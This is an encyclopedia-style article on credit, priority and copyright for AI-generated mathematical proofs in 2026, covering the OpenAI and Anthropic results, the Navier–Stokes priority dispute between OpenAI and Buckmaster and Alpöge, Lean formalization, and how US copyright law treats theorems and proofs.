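# Intellectual property and credit for AI-generated mathematical proofs

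## The proofs, the Financial Times report and the questions they raise

An AI-generated proof is one whose main argument an AI system produced, even if people chose the problem, prompted the system, checked the result or rewrote it. In 2026 such proofs settled a series of famous open problems, many of them at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build leading AI models ("labs"). Mathematicians have long-standing customs for deciding who proved a theorem first and whose ideas went into it. The law has separate rules on who may stop others from copying a text or using an invention. Both developed when people found their own arguments, and it is not obvious how either applies when a machine finds one.

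In late November 2026 the Financial Times reported that mathematicians' worries about AI-generated proofs included intellectual property. Three Russian outlets published accounts of the article on 28 November. The fullest is Мамров's *Математики не смогли понять доказательства теорем века от ИИ* (2026), written for Vesti, the state broadcaster's news site. Much of it concerns a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which OpenAI presented in October. The conjecture is about which topological features of spaces defined by polynomial equations come from smaller spaces of the same kind. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the Financial Times that the result had removed several technical difficulties from his own work. But nobody had yet checked the proof, and even specialists found its reasoning hard to follow. Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет* (2026) gives a longer version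 of Kim's remark, in which he is glad from a purely mathematical standpoint that the problem is solved, but does not know whether anyone understands the proof even now. A mathematician who builds on such a theorem still has to cite it, and it is unclear whom that citation credits.

Мамров's account of the Financial Times report mentions intellectual property in one clause. It says the newspaper found that AI's achievements inspire admiration, but also fears that nobody will need mathematicians, that intellectual property rights will suffer, and that results without full understanding behind them will be of little use. RT на русском's *FT* (2026) has nearly the same clause, and Life.ru omits it. None of the three accounts gives an example or specifies which rights are meant. The Russian wording (respect for rights in one, protection of property in the other) suggests rights that mathematicians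 already hold in their papers and drafts, more than ownership of the new proofs, but a translated phrase is weak evidence for that reading.

Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, is concerned that the labs' growing influence on scientific institutions could widen inequality among researchers.

Similar worries were already months old by then. In June, Hulick (2026) reported in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* that a correct AI result could still challenge the norms of checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open to everyone. In October, the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI for releasing hundreds of proofs at once, and objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, had little patience with that objection, though he agreed that mathematicians should press the labs to behave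 better. He also expected the proofs to be useful, if and when the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas. András Juhász of Oxford admitted to fearing for his job, but argued in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that many colleagues confuse that fear with the purpose of research, which he sees as enlarging public mathematical knowledge, whoever or whatever makes the discovery.

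### The results of May to November 2026

The run began in May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a long-open conjecture. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) described the period as a head-spinning month for mathematics. The conjecture dates from 1946, when Paul Erdős considered how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He showed that a grid gives many such pairs, and guessed that no other arrangement does much better. *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026) reports that the model found arrangements that do, by applying algebraic number theory to this problem in discrete geometry. In the same report, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, stressed that people took part throughout the research.

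In July OpenAI published a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks from the 1970s, together with the prompt that produced it. The same month Fortune (2026) covered Levent Alpöge's solution of the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the model Claude Fable 5. On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, on problems that had stalled for at least a decade. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), they fill 249 pages and cost about $2,000 in computing.

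The September result was bigger. OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. This resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had worked through about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the spacing of the primes, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Alpöge and internal Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis itself, which puts all the nontrivial zeros at real part 1/2 (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

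| Result | Date (2026) | Lab | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (disproved) | May | OpenAI | OpenAI's research team, as a group |
| Cycle double cover conjecture | 10 July | OpenAI | The company |
| Jacobian conjecture (settled) | July | Anthropic | Levent Alpöge |
| Ten long-stalled problems | 1 August | OpenAI | The company |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 8 September | OpenAI | OpenAI's mathematicians, as a group |
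| 372 open problems | 6 October | OpenAI | The company |
| Special case of the Hodge conjecture | October | OpenAI | The company |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Anthropic | Levent Alpöge |

Announcements and press reports credit Anthropic's results to one employee and OpenAI's to the company, its staff or its system. The organizations that confirmed the Riemann proof congratulated Alpöge personally. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to "an internal OpenAI system". Staff at both companies had directed an unreleased model, so the difference seems to reflect how each company presents its work more than how it found the proofs.

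### How an AI-generated proof is made

People usually take the first step, which is choosing the problem. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set their model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important questions. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of what followed, including its side of a dispute over priority with the mathematicians behind the rumour.

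Next, someone writes a prompt, the instruction that gives the system its task. A prompt can state only the problem, or it can also include a good deal of mathematics, such as a strategy to try, a relevant lemma or a hint that the conjecture is false. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results needed one prompt to one agent, an AI model that works through a long task on its own. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of those proofs, so outsiders cannot tell how much a person put into the other prompts.

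The machines then do nearly all of the searching. For Navier–Stokes, some 10,000 agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). They reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agent started, having exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The total for all the problems in the effort was about 300 billion tokens, which Willison prices at $15 million using the public rates for GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI sells. The October results took far less computing, with the average one using the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

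The write-up turns what the agents found into a paper. AI can draft this too, and people may edit it heavily or hardly at all. This stage matters for credit because it is when references are added, and an uncited idea will look new to most readers. OpenAI issued its October papers with protocols for revisions and citations, and promised better citations and exposition in future releases. In many cases, a computer-checkable version of the proof follows. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to produce and verify one for Navier–Stokes.

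Many people get involved again once a proof is public. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of that month's proofs and repaired 14 others, a rate of correction that Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. People also rework the arguments. The October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of the primes, do not exist. Number theorists had spent decades trying to rule them out. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a competition to find the simplest version of the argument. Ben Green of Oxford obtained a much-admired one through conversations with Astra and said that it involved no human originality. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, got a version down to three pages. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales seldom reads the AI papers directly. He asks an AI for the main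 idea, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. Some of the new versions are largely AI-generated, so human and machine contributions alternate, sometimes several times, before a result reaches its final form.

### What Lean checks

A formalization is a version of a proof written in a language that lets a computer check every step. Both labs use Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The idea of formalization is about a century old. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ, in which each statement Aᵢ either is an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The last statement is the theorem. Checking such a sequence requires no insight, so a program can do it. Lean works on the same principle, though its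 logic differs from Hilbert's in the details.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave Fortune a simple piece of reasoning that shows what this looks like. Nobody needs a calculator to see that 131 times 137 is not four million, because two odd numbers cannot multiply to an even one. In Lean the general fact and its proof could read:

```
theorem odd_times_odd (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Odd (m * n) := by
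  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨2*a*b + a + b, by rw [ha, hb]; ring⟩
```

The first two lines state the theorem that if the integers m and n are odd, so is their product. The other three prove it by writing m as 2a + 1 and n as 2b + 1, which makes the product 2(2ab + a + b) + 1, an odd number. Lean would reject the file if a step did not follow.

As noze points out, a person must still read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses the question that matters, because an error in a definition could lead Lean to certify a different and easier theorem. About 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The risk varies by case. The zeta function result leaves little room for error because its statement is nine lines long and uses the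 standard definition from Mathlib, a shared library of formalized mathematics.

A successful check also does not mean that anyone has learned much. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, by Life.ru's count, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Alpöge released it without a readable paper. Physics World reports considerable interest among mathematicians in autoformalization, the automatic translation of proofs into languages such as Lean. It also reports that the mathematician David Bessis expects people to gain very little knowledge from the technique.

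Lean also does not establish who deserves credit for a proof. It accepts the five lines above whether their writer invented the argument, found it in a textbook or took it from a colleague's notebook.

### Ownership, priority, authorship and attribution

People who argue over these proofs tend to confuse four questions, which an invented example can help separate. Suppose Ines publishes a new method for counting certain curves. Two years later Omar, who works at a lab, asks the lab's AI system to prove an old conjecture. The system finds a proof that depends on Ines's method, and the lab posts it on 5 March. Petra, at a university, posts an independent proof on 9 March that takes a different approach. That summer Ravi studies the lab's proof, finds a shorter argument for its middle section and publishes a readable paper under his own name.

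Priority is recognition as the first to obtain a result. If the posting date decides priority, it goes to the proof posted on 5 March, and Petra misses it by four days even though she did not draw on the lab's work. It is also unclear whether credit for the earlier proof should go to Omar, the lab or the system.

Authorship means being named as an author on a paper and answering for its content. Ravi is an author, so he is responsible for correcting any error in his shortcut, but he cannot claim to have proved the conjecture first.

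Ines is due attribution, though she is neither first nor an author. Attribution is an acknowledgement of whose earlier ideas, methods or results a proof uses. The lab's paper and Ravi's should both credit her in this way, but Petra's does not need to.

Ownership is a legal right to stop others from using something or to charge for its use. Ravi, his university or his publisher may own the copyright in the wording of his paper, but that would not let the owner stop Petra from teaching the theorem. The lab's priority and Ines's claim to attribution do not by themselves give either of them anything to license.

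Courts enforce ownership. The other three are matters of scholarly credit, which journals, universities, prize committees and colleagues uphold, mostly through reputation.

Priority and authorship can also be separate in real cases. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem that came to him shortly before a conference talk. He announced it in a remark at the bottom of his last slide and never wrote the paper. This gave him a claim to priority, though he was not the author of any published proof. He came to regret the claim because it removed the incentive for anyone else to write up the result.

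### Plagiarism and copyright infringement

Plagiarism is presenting someone else's ideas or words as one's own. Copyright infringement is copying protected expression, meaning particular words, images or code, without the owner's permission or a legal exception.

Suppose Ravi's paper explains Ines's method entirely in his own words and never mentions her. That is plagiarism but not copyright infringement, because he has copied none of her sentences and copyright does not protect the method. Even word-for-word copying can be plagiarism without being infringement. Someone who passed off a page of Bernhard Riemann's 1859 paper as their own would mislead readers but would not infringe copyright, because the paper's copyright expired long ago.

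If a website posts the whole of Ravi's paper under his name, and no licence or exception allows it, the site infringes the copyright but does not plagiarise, because it credits him. Ravi could correct his own fault by naming Ines, but the website needs permission even though it names Ravi.

AI-generated proofs make the first kind of case especially likely, because a model can restate a known method in new notation without reproducing a sentence of the paper that introduced it. A mathematician who finds their method uncredited in a lab's proof can complain to the lab, to a journal or to colleagues, but would usually have a weak copyright claim.

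## How priority is decided, and the Navier–Stokes dispute

Mathematicians settle priority for scholarly credit among themselves, using dated evidence of who had a complete proof and when. The usual evidence today is a preprint, a paper that its authors make public before a journal has reviewed it. Most mathematicians post theirs on arXiv, a public repository that dates each version and keeps the earlier ones, so nobody can quietly add a missing argument later. Journals also print the date they received a paper.

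Talks and letters also count, though less. A talk gives a claim witnesses, but an audience can rarely check a long argument on the spot. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in lectures in June 1993, but reviewers then found a gap, which he and Richard Taylor repaired in September 1994. A letter shows what its writer knew on a given day and who else knew it. The Paris Academy of Sciences has long accepted sealed packets from authors who want to date a result without revealing it. A mathematician can now do the same by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string that is computed from a file but can't be used to recover its contents. A Lean file would be an unusually convincing deposit, because anyone who opened it later could check that the proof had been complete on that date.

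Two people often prove the same theorem at about the same time. If neither knew of the other's argument, mathematicians normally credit both, even when one was somewhat earlier. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each proved the prime number theorem in 1896, and textbooks credit both. People who discover an overlap before they publish usually contact each other, then merge their papers or post them on the same day, each citing the other.

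In 1948 Erdős learned from a colleague that Atle Selberg had found a new formula about primes. Erdős used it to prove a further result, which Selberg then used in the first proof of the prime number theorem that avoided complex analysis. The two could not agree on a joint paper and published separately, and the dispute over credit left lasting bad feeling.

The custom on independent discovery assumes that people who work separately also get their ideas separately, which is less certain when they use the same AI model. On 23 July 2026, two teams posted proofs of the same result about unclonable encryption, a branch of quantum cryptography that relies on the fact that an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly. According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai posted first, and Seyoon Ragavan posted three hours and eighteen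 minutes later. Both papers credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core idea. Scientific American reports that Sahai and Ragavan had heard the same open question earlier that month at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science.

The teams took different approaches and, as The Decoder reports, considered merging their papers, the traditional remedy. But if a model gives much the same idea to anyone who asks, a three-hour lead mostly reflects who asked first. Ananth now asks GPT first whenever someone mentions an open problem, so near-simultaneous results are likely to become common.

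### What each side proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes dispute is between OpenAI and two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. They proved different theorems about closely related equations. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the Navier–Stokes equations are:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f,     ∇·u = 0
```

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Setting f to zero gives the unforced version of either set of equations. A solution "blows up" if the motion starts smooth but stops being smooth within a finite time, for example because the speed grows without limit.

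A force makes it easier to construct a blow-up, because a mathematician can start with the motion they want. They choose a velocity that blows up, put it into the equation and work out which force would produce it:

```
f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu
```

In most cases this force also becomes infinite, and an infinite force unsurprisingly produces an infinite speed. The prize problem therefore requires the force f to be smooth, with no jumps or infinities in it or in any of its rates of change. OpenAI describes its solution as a vortex that narrows and stretches as it spins faster. The individual terms in the equation grow without bound, but they cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

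The official problem consists of four statements, and a proof of any one of them resolves it. Statements A and B say that an unforced fluid stays smooth forever, in unbounded space and in space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D say that a fluid can break down in those same two settings, with a smooth force allowed. OpenAI proved C and D, which does not settle A or B. Scientific American reports that most experts leave out the force when they state the problem because they assume it doesn't affect whether the fluid breaks down.

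| Equations | Force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porous-media and Boussinesq equations (simpler models of fluids) | Smooth | Proved | No result announced with the proof |
| Euler | Smooth | Proved | Follows from its unforced result |
| Euler | None | Not proved | Proved |
| Navier–Stokes with weakened friction | Smooth | Announced, but not yet checked in Lean on 7 September | No result announced with the proof |
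| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | Not proved | Proved |

A force of zero is a smooth force, so OpenAI's unforced Euler theorem implies that blow-up with smooth forcing is possible. But Alpöge and Buckmaster's solution has extra structure. Their September paper on porous media, *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), describes their Euler flow as symmetric about an axis, with swirl, and driven by a force that acts only within a fixed bounded region. They also finished the solution more than two weeks before OpenAI started work. Blow-up for Euler does not similarly imply blow-up for Navier–Stokes, because even a little friction changes how the fluid behaves.

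### From 15 August to 8 September

The main evidence about what happened comes from a statement that Buckmaster released with the pair's results, OpenAI's written account, and posts by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In the table, "agreed" means both sides have given the same version.

| Date (2026) | Event | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Alpöge and Buckmaster obtain blow-up for the forced Boussinesq and Euler equations | Date from Buckmaster; OpenAI recognises their priority on forced Euler |
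| 22 August | The pair verify the Euler proof in Lean | Buckmaster's account |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour and launches its effort | Agreed that the rumour came first; how much it revealed is unknown |
| 2 September | Alpöge contacts an OpenAI employee | Bubeck's account |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI | Buckmaster's account |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents reach a Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI's account |
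| 6 September | OpenAI finishes its Lean check and speaks to Buckmaster | Agreed that they spoke; disputed what they said |
| 7 September | The pair publish, just before midnight | Public record |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes, about 12 hours later | Public record |

OpenAI's dates are consistent with each other. If the agents finished the proof on Saturday 5 September, 88 hours after the first of them started, they were launched on Tuesday 1 September or early on Wednesday. Adding another 17 hours for Lean gives Sunday, the day of the calls. The dates could still be wrong, and the logs of the agents' work would be better evidence.

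Buckmaster wrote to OpenAI on 3 September because he thought he was probably the person behind a rumour that Anthropic had solved a major problem. He said that he and Alpöge were working together in a personal capacity, with no agreement between their employers, and would soon post a paper and its formalization together. By his account, OpenAI replied that day, offered computing power, and asked for details so that the two sides could avoid competing. He put off a conversation until the following week. OpenAI's written account begins when it contacted the pair, after the Lean check on 6 September, and does not mention this exchange.

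The pair had meant to spend weeks making their proofs readable. They published early after word of their progress reached OpenAI, and Quanta Magazine quotes Buckmaster's apology for one of the papers, which he called "AI slop". But the release also included Lean files that anyone could check, as TNW noted. That night, according to Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup*, Terence Tao remarked that the pair's method did not seem far, in principle, from showing a blow-up for Navier–Stokes as well. OpenAI already had such a proof by then.

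People disagree about how similar the two approaches are, and OpenAI's own descriptions are hard to reconcile. At a briefing on 8 September, Bubeck said that the company's model had solved Euler by totally different means. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports, however, that the Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI's written account says that the proofs "differ significantly", and Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. Both descriptions could be partly right if the proofs share a general strategy but carry it out differently.

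Similarity would not establish that OpenAI learned anything from the pair, because both sides built on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Buckmaster replies that almost nobody else was pursuing the forced route, and that a model would not arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI says it gave all four official statements to separate groups of agents, so some of them were bound to try a smooth force, whether or not anyone had heard of the pair's work. This partly answers Buckmaster because it explains why agents attempted C and D, but it does not explain why this attempt succeeded so quickly. Buckmaster also asked whether the model had learned from drafts that the pair had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The company thinks this is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

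### The authorship offers

In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck wrote that an internal model had proved Navier–Stokes with very little human input, and that "all the academic accolades" would go to Alpöge and Buckmaster. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that he has confirmed the text. OpenAI believed at the time that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved the same problem. When Alpöge asked for the exact theorem, Bubeck answered that it was forced blow-up in unbounded and in periodic space, which the pair had not proved.

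By custom, priority belongs to whoever proves a result first. The pair had not proved Navier–Stokes first, so OpenAI could not give them priority for it, though it could share authorship of a paper or praise earlier work. OpenAI now claims priority for Navier–Stokes and recognises the pair's priority for forced Euler.

Both sides agree that OpenAI offered to let the pair publish first, and that it proposed a paper on the Navier–Stokes proof with Buckmaster as an author. Buckmaster says he would have written the paper alone and acknowledged that an OpenAI model had found the result, while Bubeck and Altman say he would have been lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof. Altman also says the company offered to suggest the pair for the Clay prize. Buckmaster declined the proposals.

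The sharpest disagreement is about Alpöge's authorship. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says he remarked that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, and that he meant the rewrite of OpenAI's proof, which he thought a competitor's employee should not author. Buckmaster describes the proposed paper as being about the Navier–Stokes result, so the two men may be describing the same proposal. If so, they disagree about whether leaving Alpöge out of it slighted his work or reasonably limited a rival's access to OpenAI's work.

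Whether Alpöge acted independently of Anthropic matters to that argument. Buckmaster says that his project with Alpöge was a purely personal collaboration and that they used several companies' models. Bubeck says that the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models on the Euler proof, and that Alpöge's posts made their project look at least partly like an Anthropic effort. He also says that he wanted to give them access to OpenAI's internal model so that they could try to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but did not know how to do that with an Anthropic employee involved. Because Alpöge did not join the calls, Bubeck felt that he was negotiating with Anthropic through Buckmaster.

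Both men agree that Bubeck made a remark about Buckmaster's career. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) gives Buckmaster's version, in which Buckmaster threatened to make their dealings public and Bubeck asked why he would ruin his own career. Bubeck says he was responding to unfounded accusations, withdrew the remark at once, and deeply apologises for his choice of words. Altman defended him within half an hour, writing that everyone on the team had acted with integrity. No recording or independent inquiry has settled what the two men said.

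They also disagree about how much people contributed. Buckmaster says he first heard that the model had simply received the problem statement, then learned during the calls that a team had worked on the problem. Bubeck replies that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much to the mathematics. OpenAI's written account partly supports both points. Its staff moved agents between problems, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex to pass the best ideas from one group to another. The staff therefore substantially directed the search, even if they supplied no mathematical ideas.

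### Credit since mid-September

In later papers, other specialists have mostly assigned credit theorem by theorem. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, start from what they call OpenAI's forced blow-up solution. They insert a shrunken copy of it into other flows and show that near any smooth solution there is another that blows up. In October, *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) credited Alpöge and Buckmaster with the forced Euler construction and treated the unforced one as a separate result.

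Work on forced Navier–Stokes cites both sides of the dispute. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (September 2026) cites the pair's Euler preprint and OpenAI's manuscripts on Navier–Stokes (166 pages) and Euler (57 pages). The sequel, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (November 2026), still cites the central papers as manuscripts. Specialists were therefore assigning credit well before any journal had published the results.

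This pattern matches the division OpenAI proposed on 8 September, and neither side appears to have added to its account of the calls since then. But citations only show whose theorem an author used, not what OpenAI's staff had heard when they decided what their agents should work on.

### How a rumour can direct computing power

A rumour that someone has solved a problem is useful even if it contains no mathematics, because it suggests that current methods can solve the problem. That is often what a rival most wants to know before committing money to it. The rumour can be useful even if it is wrong. OpenAI heard that two Millennium problems had been solved, when Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved neither.

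A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any lab's actual estimates. Suppose a lab is considering six famous problems and gives each a 10% chance of being within reach of its model. (The figure is not absurd, since Aaronson put the success rate of OpenAI's October effort at about 10% of the problems it tried.) Suppose also that a rumour of a solution reaches the lab half the time when a problem is within reach, and 5% of the time when it is not. If a rumour names one problem, Bayes' rule gives the new chance that it is within reach:

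```
(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53
```

A vaguer rumour, that someone has solved one of the six problems, is less useful. Before hearing it, the lab puts the chance that at least one problem is within reach at 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Assuming the same rates of true and false rumours, hearing it raises that chance to 90%. Since the six problems are equally promising, each then has a 19% chance of being within reach. If an attempt costs $5 million and succeeds 60% of the time on a problem within reach, the lab's prospects are as follows.

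| What the lab has heard | Chance that a given problem is within reach | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected spending per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 6% | $83 million |
| "Someone has solved one of the six" | 19% | 12% | $43 million |
| "Someone has solved this one" | 53% | 32% | $16 million |

On these assumptions, a rumour that identifies the problem cuts a lab's expected cost of a proof by about four-fifths. If the lab also hears about the method, for instance that the solution uses a smooth force, it could save more because it would know which version of the problem to try.

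OpenAI's initial broad search looks like a response to a vague rumour. The company says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after its agents unexpectedly solved unforced Euler, which would be a good reason to do so without any outside information.

However, the dates also allow for another influence on the choice of problem. The Euler work took about 50 hours, so even agents that started on 1 September could not have finished before 3 September. On that day Buckmaster, a specialist in fluid equations, told someone at OpenAI that the rumour was probably about him. His email did not name a problem, but his field was easy to look up. OpenAI has acknowledged that by 6 September it believed, from the rumour, that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes. In its account, OpenAI does not say when it formed that belief, or whether the recipient passed the email on to the people directing the agents. If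 those people connected the rumour to Navier–Stokes before moving their agents, it influenced their choice of problem; otherwise, it did little more than prompt them to start the effort.

Until recently, a rumour of a finished proof gave rivals little time to act, because finding a proof might take them two years while writing it up might take a colleague two weeks. Alpöge and Buckmaster waited 16 days between their Lean check and their release. OpenAI took about 105 hours to find and verify its proof, so it could have done this three times in a row during those 16 days. A sealed packet or a hash would have proved when the pair had their result, but it would not have stopped anyone from acting on the news.

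The customs of priority don't forbid this. Aaronson, defending the October release against its critics, called it a core principle that anyone may try to solve an open problem, including a hated corporation. Buckmaster's complaint is compatible with that principle, because he objected mainly to how OpenAI treated the pair and how it might present the history. Mills raises the harder problem that a company that supplies researchers with their tools can also compete with them and spend far more than they can.

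Researchers and labs have good reason to take such rumours seriously. In late November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that he could not dismiss talk of labs breaking widely used encryption, because so many earlier rumours about the labs' mathematical breakthroughs had turned out to be true. In the calculation, a rumour is more informative, and so more valuable to a competitor, when more of the earlier ones were true.

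### The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November two labs released proofs of the same conjecture within hours of each other. The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are longer sums of products, with some minus signs in the determinant and none in the permanent. Computers can calculate determinants quickly. The conjecture, which Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s, is that no comparably efficient method exists for permanents.

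In the conjecture, efficiency means using few additions and multiplications. VP is the class of polynomials of moderate degree that can be computed in a number of these steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the size of the problem. VNP is a larger class, and the permanent is one of its hardest members, so VP and VNP differ if the permanent lies outside VP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow called Anthropic's proof the most important result of the year in computational complexity, at least for now. He explains that the proof shows that, over ordinary numbers, computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps for some positive constant c.

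That is enough because a fixed power n^k equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for every k, so the bound for the permanent outgrows every fixed power. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI proved the same separation with a weaker bound, which has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds are far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes, so there is still room for a stronger theorem.

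By the ordinary custom, Anthropic has priority. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that it published about four hours before OpenAI. Anthropic also has the stronger bound. OpenAI's proof is probably an independent discovery, though this is less clear. 张 reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Four hours is also very little time to find, write up and formalize a proof, since OpenAI's model took 17 hours just to formalize the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI had therefore probably done most of the work before Anthropic published, although it may have released its proof earlier than planned after seeing Anthropic's. OpenAI may also have decided to attempt the problem because it heard that Anthropic was close to a proof, but it could still have found its own proof independently.

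Priority was simpler to establish here than in September because both labs had proved the same conjecture and the order of release was clear. Each lab posted its paper in its own repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, rather than relying on arXiv for the date. Git, the software behind these repositories, lets authors set the dates on their own changes, so those dates are weaker evidence than an arXiv timestamp. But people were watching the releases, and Aaronson recorded their order the next day.

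## Copyright in a theorem, its written proof and its computer code

Anthropic's four-hour lead on VP ≠ VNP gave it priority, but no legal control over how others use the proof. Copyright arises automatically when a person writes an original text, and lets the owner stop others from copying it. On 22 November 2026, two days after the Riemann proof came out, theHigherGeometer (2026) asked on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, whether a proof that an employee generates belongs to the company as a "work for hire", whether nobody owns it if an AI generated it, and whether an author's moral rights apply at all.

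The answers differ from one part of a proof to another. In US law the position is roughly this:

| Part | Can copyright cover it? | Who could hold the copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | No | Nobody |
| Line of argument | No | Nobody |
| Prose | Yes, where a person chose the words | The writer, or an employer or publisher |
| Diagrams | The drawing, if a person made it, but not the relationships it shows | The person who drew it, or an employer or publisher |
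| Lean code | Only choices that a person made and the mathematics did not dictate | The programmer, or an employer |

### Why nobody owns a theorem

In the United States, copyright protects expression but not ideas. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 102(b)) excludes any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle or discovery, however an author describes it. The list is broad enough to exclude theorems whether mathematicians discover or invent them, a question on which philosophers disagree. It also excludes a line of argument, as a method of reaching the theorem.

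The rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1879. Charles Selden had published a book explaining a system of bookkeeping, with blank forms for using it. Baker sold forms that worked in a similar way, and Selden's widow sued. The court held that copyright covered Selden's explanation of the system but not the system itself, which only a patent could have protected. It gave the example of a mathematical book, whose copyright does not let its author stop an engineer from using the methods in it or the diagrams that explain them.

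Anyone is therefore free to use the theorem and argument of an AI-generated proof, just as if a person had found them. In the earlier example, the lab cannot charge Ravi for using the theorem or argument in its proof.

Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect expression when there are only a few ways to express the idea. For example, most writers would prove that the product of two odd numbers is odd in roughly these words: "Let m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1. Then mn = 2(2ab + a + b) + 1, which is odd." Someone else could change the letters or write "hence", but owning the copyright in those two sentences would come close to owning the argument.

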